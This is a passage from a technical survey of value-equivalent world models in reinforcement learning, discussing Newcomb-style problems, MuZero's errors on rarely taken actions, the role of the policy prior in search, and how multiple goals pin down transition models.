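When the predictor knows only the policy, the model fitted at $q = 0.9$ correctly predicts the effect of a one-off deviation. If the agent draws "both boxes" once and its policy stays the same, it gains exactly 1,000. Conditional and interventional predictions agree here because the draw is independent of the box's contents. For a lasting change to always taking both boxes, however, the model predicts 901,000, while that policy actually earns 1,000.

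A different model gets the lasting changes right. The real average for a policy is

$$q\cdot 1{,}000{,}000\,q + (1-q)(1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000) = 1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000\,(1-q).$$

A model that assigns 1,000,000 to one box and 1,000 to both therefore gives the right value for every policy. It meets Grimm and colleagues' condition for proper value equivalence, if we extend that condition to environments of this kind, and a planner that uses it takes one box. But it is wrong about one-off deviations. For an agent that always takes one box, it predicts that a single unforeseen switch to both would lose 999,000, when the switch would gain 1,000. In an ordinary environment, a model that matches the values of all deterministic policies always gets the sign of such a deviation right, but that guarantee does not hold when rewards depend on the agent's policy.

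Both models predict the correct average of 900,100 for the policy with $q = 0.9$. The average for that policy alone can't distinguish them, but the average for any other value of $q$ rules out the fitted model. MuZero's loss is computed separately for each action, so on fresh data it is lower for the fitted model, which leads to the worse plan.

When the predictor foresees the agent's random draw, the model that assigns 1,000,000 to taking one box and 1,000 to taking both correctly predicts the value of every policy and the reward conditional on each action. But its interventional predictions are wrong, because if someone overrode the agent's action after the predictor had filled the boxes, taking both would bring 1,000 more than taking one. The agent can't discover this by exploring, since the predictor also foresees its random moves. It doesn't need to discover it if it will always choose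 its actions in the way the predictor foresees.

In some environments, no model of rewards and transitions is right about every policy. In Death in Damascus, another puzzle that Bell and colleagues analyse, the agent chooses between two cities and gets a reward of 10 if it survives, which happens when Death has gone to the other city. Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. If the agent picks Damascus with probability $p$, it earns $20p(1-p)$ on average, which is 0 for both deterministic policies and 5 for an even mixture. A model with one state and two actions that matches both deterministic policies must give every mixture a value of 0. The only optimal policy is random, so the result that matching deterministic policies is enough for optimal planning also fails here.

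A predictor that learns from the agent's past actions is easier to model. Suppose it fills the box whenever the agent took one box last time. Adding the last action to the state makes this an ordinary Markov decision process. Taking both boxes gains 1,000 now and loses 1,000,000 one step later, so taking one box is better for any discount factor above 0.001. MuZero could learn this from its records if its inputs include the previous action. Adding the last action doesn't work for a predictor that reads the agent's program, because no single action changes the program.

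### Which policies a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues ask what happens to agents that learn a value for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest value. They call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected return, given that the agent follows that policy. Their main theorem requires two conditions:

- The agent is greedy in the limit, which means that the probability of its taking an action with the highest learned value approaches 1.
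- If its policy converges, its learned values converge to the true action values under the limiting policy.

If such an agent's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state the agent visits infinitely often. Common methods such as Q-learning and SARSA meet the second condition when rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, provided the agent tries every action infinitely often and uses suitable learning rates.

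Ratifiability is no guide to whether a policy is good. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows the policy, the only strongly ratifiable policy is always taking both boxes, so the agent can't converge to the policy that earns a million. In Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy is choosing each city with equal probability, which is also optimal.

Several policies can also be ratifiable but differ in value. Suppose two copies of an agent each earn 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$ and 0 if they differ. "Always $a$" and "always $b$" are both strongly ratifiable. An agent that settles on $b$ earns almost nothing when it occasionally tries $a$, so it keeps choosing $b$ and earns 1 when it could earn 2.

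If the agent stops exploring, the theorem guarantees only that the actions the limiting policy takes have equal values. Untried actions may be better. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including always taking one box, so an agent could keep taking one box simply because it never found out that taking both would pay 1,000 more.

The policy may never converge. A strongly ratifiable policy always exists if the environment varies continuously with the policy, but an agent that takes the action with the highest learned value, except for rare random moves, can't settle on the even mixture in Death in Damascus. Agents that chose each action with a probability that rose smoothly with its learned value converged in an uneven version of the puzzle if they became greedy slowly enough. In a game of rock-paper-scissors with heavy penalties for losing, played against an opponent with the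 same policy, the mostly greedy agents went through longer and longer cycles.

### From learned values to a learned model with search

The theorem concerns agents that learn action values without a model, and Bell and colleagues leave model-based methods to later work. Their argument still applies to a planner under similar conditions. Suppose its policy settles at $\pi$, the model becomes accurate about the environment frozen at $\pi$, including actions that $\pi$ rarely takes, and the search finds an optimal policy of the model. The agent keeps following $\pi$ only if $\pi$ is optimal in that frozen environment. Every action $\pi$ takes must therefore have the highest value given $\pi$, so $\pi$ is strongly ratifiable. Searching deeper doesn't change this, because the search still evaluates every plan in the frozen environment.

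A real MuZero agent may not meet these conditions. It has few records of actions it rarely takes, and it still samples its moves at the end of training. An ordinary prediction error could also hide or reverse the gap of 1,000, which at $q = 0.9$ is about 0.1% of the predicted values. MuZero could therefore keep taking one box by accident, even though its training loss doesn't favor that choice.

In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) study a loop much like refitting a model and planning again. They call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment that results from deploying it. They prove that repeated optimisation converges to such a policy if the objective includes a regularisation term and the environment meets certain assumptions. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proves a similar result for predictors that change the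 data they are later retrained on.

A stable policy can be far from the best one. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows the policy, taking both boxes is stable and earns 1,000. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier work in this field aimed only for stable policies, and looks for an algorithm that reaches the optimal one.

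An agent could reach it by learning the value of policies instead of actions. In Newcomb's problem, it could record its average earnings at several values of $q$, fit the line $1{,}000 + 999{,}000\,q$ and choose $q = 1$. Bell and colleagues say that methods that learn expected return as a function of the policy avoid the problem in principle, though it isn't clear how practical they are. A network has millions of weights instead of the single number $q$, so an agent would have to generalise from a tiny sample of possible policies.

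In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that keeps a set of hypotheses about the environment without assigning a probability to each, and picks the policy with the best worst-case value. The hypotheses can describe an environment that responds to the policy, and the researchers report that the agent finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. Their implementation handles only problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes, so extending it to a planner with a learned dynamics function would take further work.

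## How accurate trained models are for actions the agent rarely takes

MuZero's loss contains no target for an action the agent never took in a given state, so the network's prediction there depends on how well it generalises from other cases. He et al. measured this in agents trained in three deterministic environments: Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart; Lunar Lander, in which it fires engines to set a spacecraft down; and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents on each of the first two and 20 on Breakout, although their list of settings shows only ten random seeds for it. They saved the networks at several stages of training to compare early models with later ones.

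### Familiar and unfamiliar sequences

The researchers measured the gap between the true and predicted returns of a sequence of actions. These returns include only the rewards along the way, so any error comes from the functions that encode the observation and predict the later steps, not from the value network.

The models should be most accurate for the agent's own behaviour, because it produced the training data. The error was close to zero for the first few steps, but it then grew with the number of steps, even within the range over which training had corrected the model (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). He et al. conclude that these models can't be fully value equivalent, since they are inaccurate even for the policy that collected the data. The measure is also lenient, because it averages the differences over all the sequences that the policy might produce,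 so an overestimate for one sequence can cancel an underestimate for another.

To test the model on unfamiliar behaviour, the researchers evaluated it on every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, which has two possible actions, and every sequence of four in the other two environments, which each have four. This gives 256 sequences from each starting state. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them and averaged the errors at each rank over many states. In all three environments, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer as training went on, perhaps because the agent's behaviour became less random.

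Part of this pattern may come from Cart Pole's reward, which is 1 for every step until the pole falls. A trained agent rarely drops the pole, so its usual action sequences all earn nearly the same total reward, while an unlikely sequence, such as a long run of pushes in one direction, can end the episode. A model that ignored the actions and always predicted 1 would be right about the familiar sequences and wrong about many of the others. The trend therefore shows that the model is unreliable for unlikely actions, which misleads a planner whatever the cause, but it doesn't show how much the model has learned about those actions' effects.

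The starting states in this test all came from the agent's own play, so only the actions were unfamiliar. Guei and colleagues varied the states instead, running their final networks on 500 recent games and 500 from the start of training, which contain positions a skilled player rarely reaches. Errors in the predicted observations, hidden states, policies and values were generally larger on the early games, although the model followed the recorded actions in both cases.

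### Early models and better policies

Many unlikely action sequences are ones no sensible agent would choose, so He and colleagues also tested each saved model on the policies the same agent followed at other stages of training.

Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards. Extending the test to 50 steps made the errors much larger and the mismatch between models and policies more pronounced in all three environments.

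A planner with an early model therefore has trouble recognising the policies it would benefit most from finding. He and colleagues point out that searching deeper doesn't help if the model doesn't show that a good policy is good. The agent has to improve in smaller steps instead, collecting new data after each one.

### Planning with and without the policy prior

A second set of experiments tested how these errors affect planning. The researchers ran MuZero's tree search with the learned model and with the true one, each with both the agent's policy prior and a uniform prior, which doesn't steer the search toward any action. To isolate the model's effect, they removed the value network and instead estimated the remaining value at the end of each path by playing random actions inside the model.

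| Environment | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some degree, but far worse than with the true model | Better than the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Improves with more simulations, but never beats the prior alone |

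"The prior alone" means an agent that samples its actions directly from the policy network, without searching. Even in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, searching with the learned model improved on this agent much less than searching with the true model did.

These tests probably make the learned model look worse than it is in MuZero's usual search. Random play produces mostly unfamiliar sequences, on which the model is least accurate. The paths could also be up to 128 steps long in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, well beyond the ten and five steps used in training. In the same experiments, full MuZero agents with their value networks did much better than their policy priors throughout training, but we can't tell from that comparison how much the model contributed and how much the value network did.

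The policy prior makes tree search more efficient by reducing the time spent on poor actions. If that were its only benefit, a large enough search should do nearly as well without it. The gap between searches with and without the prior shrank with more simulations under the true model, but under the learned model it was wider in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and did not close quickly.

He et al. suspected that the policy prior also keeps the search where the model is accurate. They tested this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps by measuring the model's error along the search's simulated paths. The errors were smaller with the policy prior than with a uniform prior. The visits at the root also stayed closer to the policy network's probabilities, so the search was following familiar behaviour.

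### What the prior hides, and what it costs

A calculation with MuZero's search formula shows how strong this protection can be. Suppose the policy prior at the root gives 98% to a familiar action and 2% to an unfamiliar one, and the familiar action's rescaled value stays at 0.5. The search counts the value of an untried action as 0. After 50 simulations, the familiar action scores about 0.67 and the unfamiliar one about 0.18, so all 50 have gone to the familiar action. Without added noise, the search would first try the unfamiliar action after nearly 500 simulations.

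In an Atari search of 50 simulations, what the model would have predicted for the unfamiliar action therefore doesn't affect the agent's choice. The agent would still choose well even if that prediction were a huge overestimate, so a high score is weak evidence that a model is right about actions the agent rarely takes.

The same calculation applies if the unfamiliar action is the better one. Even a model that predicts its value perfectly can't help, because the search never evaluates that action. Training then lowers the action's prior further, because the policy network learns to match the visit counts and this action has none. The agent collects no new data about it unless random exploration selects it.

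Replacing the prior with a uniform one would remove this bias but expose the agent to the model's errors, and doing so failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The prior depends only on how familiar an action is, so it limits useful discoveries as well as harmful errors, an effect He et al. describe as conservative planning.

They also speculate that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the agent a richer way to represent values and policies, since its ability to improve a policy through planning seems limited. Their evidence is stronger for the limits on planning than for the benefit to representation. They did not train an agent with an equally rich network and no search, so they can't tell how much of MuZero's success comes from representation.

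### How much planning contributes

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* by removing parts of the search. They used eight tasks: 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, three Atari-style games and three simulated control problems. The scores below are medians across the tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%.

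| Where the agent uses the full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

Search matters a great deal during training but less at the final test, because the policy network has by then absorbed most of what the search found. Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, still benefited strongly from search at test time. These results are consistent with a model that is reliable only near the agent's current behaviour. Each search with such a model can improve the policy only a little, but the improvements can add up to a large gain over thousands of rounds of search and new data. Planning can therefore contribute a lot over the whole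 of training even if it helps little in one fixed network, as He and colleagues found.

Limiting the search tree to two steps during training also made little difference in most tasks, and still gave reasonable results in Sokoban and Go. At that depth, most of a prediction comes from the value network, and the dynamics function has few steps over which to accumulate errors.

### Wrong values in a perfect simulator

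A search with accurate dynamics can still fail if the value at the end of a path is wrong. Hamrick and colleagues separated these two sources of error by giving trained agents the true simulator instead of the learned model, which made the rewards and transitions in the search exact. They then replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy prior.

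Performance fell sharply with both the simulator and the learned model. In Sokoban, the agent has five actions, so a search of five steps tries each action once and picks the one with the highest value. This did far worse than following the policy network without any search. Because the simulator was exact, the problem had to be errors in the values. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value network makes larger errors after actions the agent is unlikely to take.

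This experiment removed the learned dynamics and kept the value network, while He and colleagues did the opposite. Planning failed in both cases without the policy prior. The prior therefore compensates for errors in two parts of an action counterfactual, the dynamics and the value estimate, and a designer who fixed only the dynamics function would still need it.

In a related test, researchers trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, after which performance dropped sharply. The true simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but scores still levelled off well below those of an agent trained on the new mazes. Scores began to fall at 3,125 simulations, even though the simulator makes no errors. In an unfamiliar maze, the policy and value networks are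 themselves unreliable, so the prior can no longer guide the search towards actions whose values are accurate.

### Hidden states that drift away

Another way to examine a trained model is to compare its imagined hidden states with those it computes from real observations. De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) did this in *Visualizing MuZero Models* for MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Two numbers, the car's position and its speed, describe the true state. The researchers used a small network whose hidden states have only four numbers, and projected these onto three dimensions to plot them.

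The network had largely reconstructed the two-dimensional space of positions and speeds, although its training never used them as targets. It had also stretched that space to separate states with very different values, even when their positions and speeds were similar. But when the researchers ran the dynamics function forward from a real state, the imagined path often left the region that contained the encodings of real observations. MuZero's loss does not require the imagined and real paths to coincide, even though both followed the same actions.

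This drift is not necessarily an error, since two different hidden states can give the same rewards, values and policies. To test whether it did any harm, de Vries and colleagues let the agents see the true state only at fixed intervals, so that they had to rely on their imagined states in between. All of the agents still solved the task with ten steps between observations, although training had unrolled the model for only three. One agent, trained with an extra penalty on the distance between imagined and encoded hidden states, succeeded with gaps of up to 200 steps.

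The blindfold results come from a single run of each variant. They also test only the agent's preferred actions, which keep it on a familiar path in a deterministic task. A model could pass this test perfectly and still be unable to predict what would happen if the agent turned around halfway up the hill.

The extra penalty, and a second one for hidden states that failed to reproduce the observations, made agents learn faster in MountainCar, where the only reward comes at the end, but neither helped in Cart Pole. Hamrick and colleagues also trained a version of MuZero to reconstruct its observations, and found its model slightly more accurate but its overall behaviour much the same. He and colleagues acknowledge that their error measurements may not carry over to agents with richer training losses, because they studied MuZero without such additions, in small deterministic environments. They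 expect those losses to help most when data are scarce.

### When averaging helps

MuZero's search averages many values, so some errors may cancel. Guei and colleagues tested this by comparing averages of 1, 15 and 30 successive imagined values with averages of the network's values for the corresponding real observations. In Go and Gomoku, a search with 400 simulations reaches a depth of about 15 steps, and one with more than 10,000 reaches about 30.

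In Go, the average of several values was much more accurate than a single value, apparently because the model overestimated some positions and underestimated others. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference. The errors there stayed within a limited range but were consistently in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove that kind of error.

Guei and colleagues use these findings to argue that a search can still converge on the best action if its errors average out to zero. The argument is sound on that assumption, but their measurements don't show that the assumption holds for rarely taken actions. The imagined steps followed recorded games, and they measured errors against the network's own value for the real observation, which may itself be wrong. For an unfamiliar action, there is no particular reason to expect the network's errors to average out. In gridworld experiments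 by Wang and colleagues, random noise in a model largely cancelled out across the many paths that their planner compared. The errors of trained networks, however, were correlated from one imagined step to the next, and an agent that planned with such a network could end up walking in circles.

The decoded search trees also include branches that no real game could contain. In Gomoku, a move onto an occupied point produced a blurry board. In one tree, the search continued after Black had won, and White completed five in a row as well. The predicted value hardly changed and still favoured Black. More generally, the values remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game, which is a case that training covers.

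### Larger searches weaken the protection

The policy prior loses influence as visits accumulate, so a larger search should try more of the actions that were rare in the model's training data. Guei and colleagues trained their agents with 16 to 18 simulations per move and tested them with many more. In Go and Gomoku, larger searches kept improving play. Pong scores stayed the same, since the agents already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance declined once searches reached thousands of simulations.

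Hamrick and colleagues found a milder version of this at 625 simulations, where the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual search. Scores fell on Minipacman, rose slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban, and showed no overall change on the other tasks. With the true simulator, more simulations improved scores on most tasks, but usually only a little. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled. In that game, the simulator gives the agent information that the screen doesn't show, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible, so the comparison exaggerates what a better learned model could achieve.

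Larger searches also follow longer paths, on which errors build up even for familiar actions. These experiments can't separate that effect from the weakening of the prior. In either case, extra computation can make the agent worse, and a designer who tests only with a small search won't see it.

### A model with small reward errors and poor plans

More recent measurements cover larger models. Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, studied TD-MPC2, a family of agents that control simulated robots by planning with a learned model. Its developers released five sizes, each trained on 80 tasks, and Vakalis tested all five on the task of making a simulated cheetah run.

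The study's main measure, the operator error, compares the hidden state the model imagines after five steps of recorded actions with the encoding of the real state that followed. The comparison covers the predicted reward, the predicted value and the 16 main directions in which the hidden states vary. Each difference is divided by the normal spread of that quantity, so an error of 1 is as large as the typical variation between states.

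| Parameters | Return | Operator error | Reward error | Error in the Bellman update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.3 | 0.91 | 0.042 | 2.65 |
| 5 million | 26.1 | 0.30 | 0.028 | 1.33 |
| 19 million | 91.5 | 0.28 | 0.053 | 2.78 |
| 48 million | 43.9 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 2.67 |
| 317 million | 0.9 | 2.62 | 0.091 | 6.73 |

The reward error stayed between 0.028 and 0.091 across the five model sizes, while the operator error ranged from 0.28 to 2.62. The largest model had by far the highest operator error, and its return collapsed to 0.9. The rank correlation with return was −0.90 for the operator error, −0.30 for the reward error and −0.10 for the error in the Bellman update. Vakalis concludes that checks on reward and value can miss a failure that ruins planning, and recommends reporting the operator error as well.

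The figures support this only in part. The largest model also had the highest reward error and more than twice the Bellman error of any other, so both of the usual checks identified the worst model. Their main failure was in ranking the other four. When Vakalis divided the reward and value errors by their normal spread, as the operator error does, those errors also ranked the models correctly. The usual measures may therefore have failed more because of their scale than because they leave out the rest of the hidden state.

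The comparison also covers only five models on one task, all with low returns, whereas Hamrick and colleagues' MuZero agents scored about 886 on the same running task. The largest TD-MPC2 model's failure was specific to the cheetah. It planned well on some of the other tasks, with returns of roughly 800 to 930 for walking and for a simple reaching task, and its operator error was low there.

TD-MPC2 isn't a pure value-equivalent model either. Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, note that it trains its hidden states to predict future ones. A large operator error therefore shows that the model failed at something it was explicitly trained to do. Vakalis used recorded actions throughout, so the measurements don't show how any of the models respond to actions that the agent rarely takes.

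### Planning from a fixed set of data

Hu and Xu studied a setting where errors about unfamiliar actions are especially dangerous. Their agent, VPFlow, learns only from fixed recordings, so when its model overrates an action, the agent can't discover the error by trying the action. They trained it on 30 sets of recordings of simulated robots that move through mazes or handle objects. The model learns only to predict a value, which measures how close the robot is to completing its task.

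They also built a version that learns to predict its next hidden state instead, and compared the two on four of the datasets. The second version's hidden-state errors were between ten and a hundred million times smaller, but it did not plan better on any of the four. On one object-handling dataset, it succeeded 28.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the value-trained version. On another, it never succeeded, because its encoder had learned to give all observations nearly the same hidden state, which is trivial to predict. Other agents that predict hidden states include safeguards against this, but this version had none. The result therefore supports the claim that hidden-state error is a poor guide to planning more strongly than the claim that value prediction beats a well-built alternative.

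In the same study, Hu and Xu directly tested how much a planner gains by staying close to familiar behaviour. VPFlow has a policy network that turns random numbers into short action sequences resembling those in the recordings. Its planner varies the random numbers and keeps the ones whose actions the model rates highly, so every plan it considers comes from the policy network. They compared this planner with one that searched over the actions directly.

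| Planner | Average success over 30 datasets |
|---|---|
| None (the policy network acts alone) | 28.0% |
| Search over actions directly | 10.0% |
| Standard search over the policy network's random inputs | 40.2% |
| VPFlow's own search over the same inputs | 52.1% |

Searching over actions directly was worse than not planning at all. The researchers attribute this to the model overrating unfamiliar actions, which a search for the highest score tends to find. The standard search over random inputs uses a similar procedure and did four times as well, so most of the difference comes from which actions the planner can evaluate. The policy network restricts the search much as the policy prior does in MuZero, but more tightly. A longer MuZero search will eventually try an action with a low prior, whereas VPFlow's planner can't evaluate even a good sequence if its policy network doesn't produce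 it.

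## How adding goals forces more of the model to be right

A model trained for a single goal can have the right values for every policy and still be wrong about where actions lead. In the three-state world of home, left and right, both side states lead back home and only home brings a reward, so the values are the same whether an action leads left or right. Adding a second goal can rule out this kind of error.

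Suppose the discount factor is ½ and the agent always takes the same action. From home, this action keeps the agent at home with probability 0.5, moves it left with probability 0.4 and moves it right with probability 0.1. A faulty model swaps the probabilities of moving left and right. Each goal in the table gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in the named state.

| Goal | True value of home | Faulty model's value of home |
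|---|---|---|
| Be at home | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Be on the left | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Be on the right | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Training on the first goal alone can't detect the fault. If training also checks the values for the goal of being on the left, the model must also have the correct chance of going left. Its chance of going right must then be correct too, because the three chances add up to 1.

### A separate goal for each state

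In the limiting case, every state has its own goal. For a fixed policy $\pi$, let $P_\pi$ be the matrix whose row $s$ gives the probability of each next state when the agent follows $\pi$ from $s$. Goal $j$ gives a reward of 1 in state $j$ and 0 elsewhere, and the model is given this reward function instead of learning it.

The expected reward after $t$ steps is then the probability of being in state $j$ at that time, which is an entry of the matrix $P_\pi^t$. If we put the values for all the goals side by side, with one column per goal, we get

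$$V_\pi = I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}.$$

The last step holds because multiplying the sum by $I - \gamma P_\pi$ cancels every term except $I$. Solving for the transitions gives

$$P_\pi = \frac{1}{\gamma}\left(I - V_\pi^{-1}\right).$$

Any model with the right values for all these goals therefore has the right transitions under $\pi$.

For the machine whose owner always runs it, with a discount factor of ½, the values are as follows.

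| Starting state | Goal: working | Goal: worn |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Worn | 0 | 2 |

The formula then gives

$$V^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 3/4 & -1/4 \\ 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = 2\,(I - V^{-1}) = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the top row of $P$, a working machine has an even chance of wearing out, and in the bottom row, a worn machine stays worn. Both rows are correct, but neither involves a repair. To find the transitions under repair, we need the values of "always repair", which are 2 and 0 from the working state and 1 and 1 from the worn state. The same calculation then gives a matrix in which every repair leads to a working machine.

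Together, the two policies take both actions in both states, so their values determine the whole environment. The same is true in any finite environment for a set of deterministic policies that together take every action in every state.

One of the goals is redundant because every step earns a reward under exactly one goal. Each row of values therefore adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the last column can be computed from the others.

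The derivation fails if the model's rewards for the goals can differ from the true ones. A model in which the machine never changes state could then reproduce the whole "always run" table by giving half of each listed value as the reward at every step. MuZero learns its rewards, but its loss compares them with the recorded ones, which prevents this for actions the agent has taken.

With a goal for each state, small errors in the values also lead to only small errors in the next-state probabilities. Letcher and colleagues prove this for agents that follow the same policy whatever the goal. If the errors in an action's values add up to at most $\epsilon$ over all the goals, and $\epsilon$ is below ½, the errors in its next-state probabilities add up to at most $4\epsilon/(1-2\epsilon)$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, this bound is about 0.04.

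### How few goals are enough

Letcher and colleagues study agents that learn action values for several goals, and ask when these values determine the transitions. Action values cover even the actions a policy doesn't take, so one policy per goal is enough. But the agent still needs experience of an action to learn its value correctly, and adding goals doesn't provide that experience.

In a random environment, having as many goals as states is enough for almost any choice of rewards, meaning that rewards drawn at random would fail with probability zero. Goals that each reward a single state also work if the agent follows the same policy for all of them. If its policy changes with the goal, these goals can fail for exceptional combinations of policy and discount factor.

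Fewer goals are enough when each action can lead to only a few states. If an action has at most $N$ possible next states, $N-1$ goals with generic rewards determine their probabilities when we know which states are possible, and $2N-1$ when we don't. On a grid where a move can end on the same square or one of its four neighbours, $N = 5$, so four or nine goals are enough, however large the grid is.

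If we know that the environment is deterministic, a single reward function is almost always enough to force the model to be right. Each action leads to one state, and we can identify that state by its value as long as no two states have the same value. This doesn't work in a random environment, because a mixture of states can have the same average value as a single state.

The exceptions are common in practice, however, because designers like simple rewards that give many states the same value, such as a single reward at the exit of a maze. Letcher and colleagues suggest breaking these ties by adding a small random amount to each state's reward. The resulting differences are also small, so the agent's values have to be accurate enough to preserve them.

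### Reusing a model for a new goal

When a designer reuses a model trained for one goal to pursue another, it can give wrong answers about the features that the first goal ignored. Suppose the agent at home also has a second action, which leads left with probability 0.1 and right with probability 0.4. The two actions are equally good for staying at home. If the goal is to be on the left, always taking the first action is worth 0.32 and always taking the second is worth only 0.08. An agent using a model that swaps left and right for both actions would choose the second, and testing the model on the old goal would not reveal the error.

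In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue from value equivalence that a model's accuracy is well defined only relative to a set of policies and value functions. They propose that researchers declare which policies, values and outcomes a model is meant to cover.

A goal can constrain how a model predicts a feature that isn't part of the goal's definition, as long as the feature affects later reward. Letcher and colleagues demonstrated this on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They trained a model-free agent on four goals, each a target position for the fingertip. They then used P-learning, which keeps the agent's action values fixed and adjusts a candidate model until the model and the values satisfy the Bellman equation.

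The agent's action values had a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside this model were nearly optimal on three new goals. One of these was to reach a certain joint velocity, which no training goal had rewarded. Velocity determines where the fingertip goes next, so the position goals used in training depended on it indirectly. The model could still have been wrong about the colour of a light that affects nothing, however many position goals the agent had.

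There are only four goals here, while the theory's guarantee for such goals in a continuous world requires infinitely many. Something else must therefore determine what the goals leave open. For models stored as a table, the researchers prove that P-learning converges to the solution closest to its initial guess, so the initial guess determines the rest. With networks, the way the extraction method generalises may play the same role and account for some of the accuracy.

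In a second experiment, on MountainCar, the researchers trained one agent on four positions and another on four velocities. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. The researchers conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models, but here too, the shared extraction method could also have caused the shared errors. The agent's values clearly matter as well. Across Reacher agents with networks of different sizes, those with higher returns tended to have extracted models with lower error, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and error.

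### Goals and the contents of the hidden state

Adding goals can also change which features a network represents. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, separates three questions that a single measure of training loss mixes together:

- Reachability: could any training signal identify the feature?
- Admission: can a simple readout recover it from the trained hidden state?
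- Assignment: if several signals could supply the feature, which one does the network use?

Vakalis tested which features a model keeps by training it on images generated from four slowly changing numbers and a much more conspicuous distractor. The model resembled DreamerV3, an agent that learns partly by reconstructing what it observes. A linear readout of the model's hidden state explained 10% of the four numbers' variation when the model was trained to predict a single value combining them, and 76.5% when it had to predict all four. The number of recoverable features rose with the number of independent targets, from one to four. The same happened when the targets went through the model's value output, although the readouts were weaker.

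This supports training on several goals, but four rewards that all depend on the same combination of features count as one target. An extra goal also adds nothing if the model already keeps the feature it depends on for another reason, such as having to reconstruct images that plainly show it. MuZero has no reconstruction loss, so it depends more on its goals. The exact count applies to Vakalis's linear targets, and a single more complicated reward might require several features.

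A model may not learn a feature even when it could infer that feature from its observations. In another environment, the model could have inferred a hidden coefficient from the sequence of observations, but doing so would have improved its prediction loss by only about 0.3%. The trained model didn't contain the coefficient until Vakalis added an output that had to predict it.

Vakalis expected a network to rely on whichever signal would raise the training loss most if removed, but this prediction was wrong. So knowing what a loss rewards is not enough to tell how the network obtains a feature. Even when a feature is present, it may not change correctly when the model takes an imagined action. For example, a designer who finds that the hidden state encodes a key's position still has to test what the model predicts after "pick up the key".

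### What an agent's choices reveal

An agent's choices, like its values, provide information about a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, its choices alone determine an approximate transition model. They assume nothing about the agent's architecture or training.

The results assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent observes the full state and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach this state, then be in that state at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every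 goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

The proof uses goals that work like bets. To find the chance that a working machine stays working when it runs, we could give the agent this goal:

- either run the machine first, and then see it stay working at most $k$ times in 10 runs from the working state;
- or repair it first, and then see it stay working more than $k$ times in 10 such runs.

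The first action shows which bet the agent has taken. The true chance is ½, so "at most 4" succeeds with probability 0.38 and "at most 5" with probability 0.62. A perfect agent repairs first when $k$ is 4 and runs first when $k$ is 5. The switch at 5 gives an estimate of 5/10. A less competent agent, with $\delta = 0.5$, may take the worse bet if that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. Its switch can come from 4 to 6, which gives an estimate between 0.4 and 0.6. More runs narrow the range, but ten runs already require a goal of depth 21, with two subgoals for each run and one for the first action.

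For a transition with true probability $p$ and estimate $\hat p$, the theorem guarantees

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The table gives this bound for $p$ = ½.

| Goal depth | Perfect agent ($\delta$ = 0) | $\delta$ = 0.5 | $\delta$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
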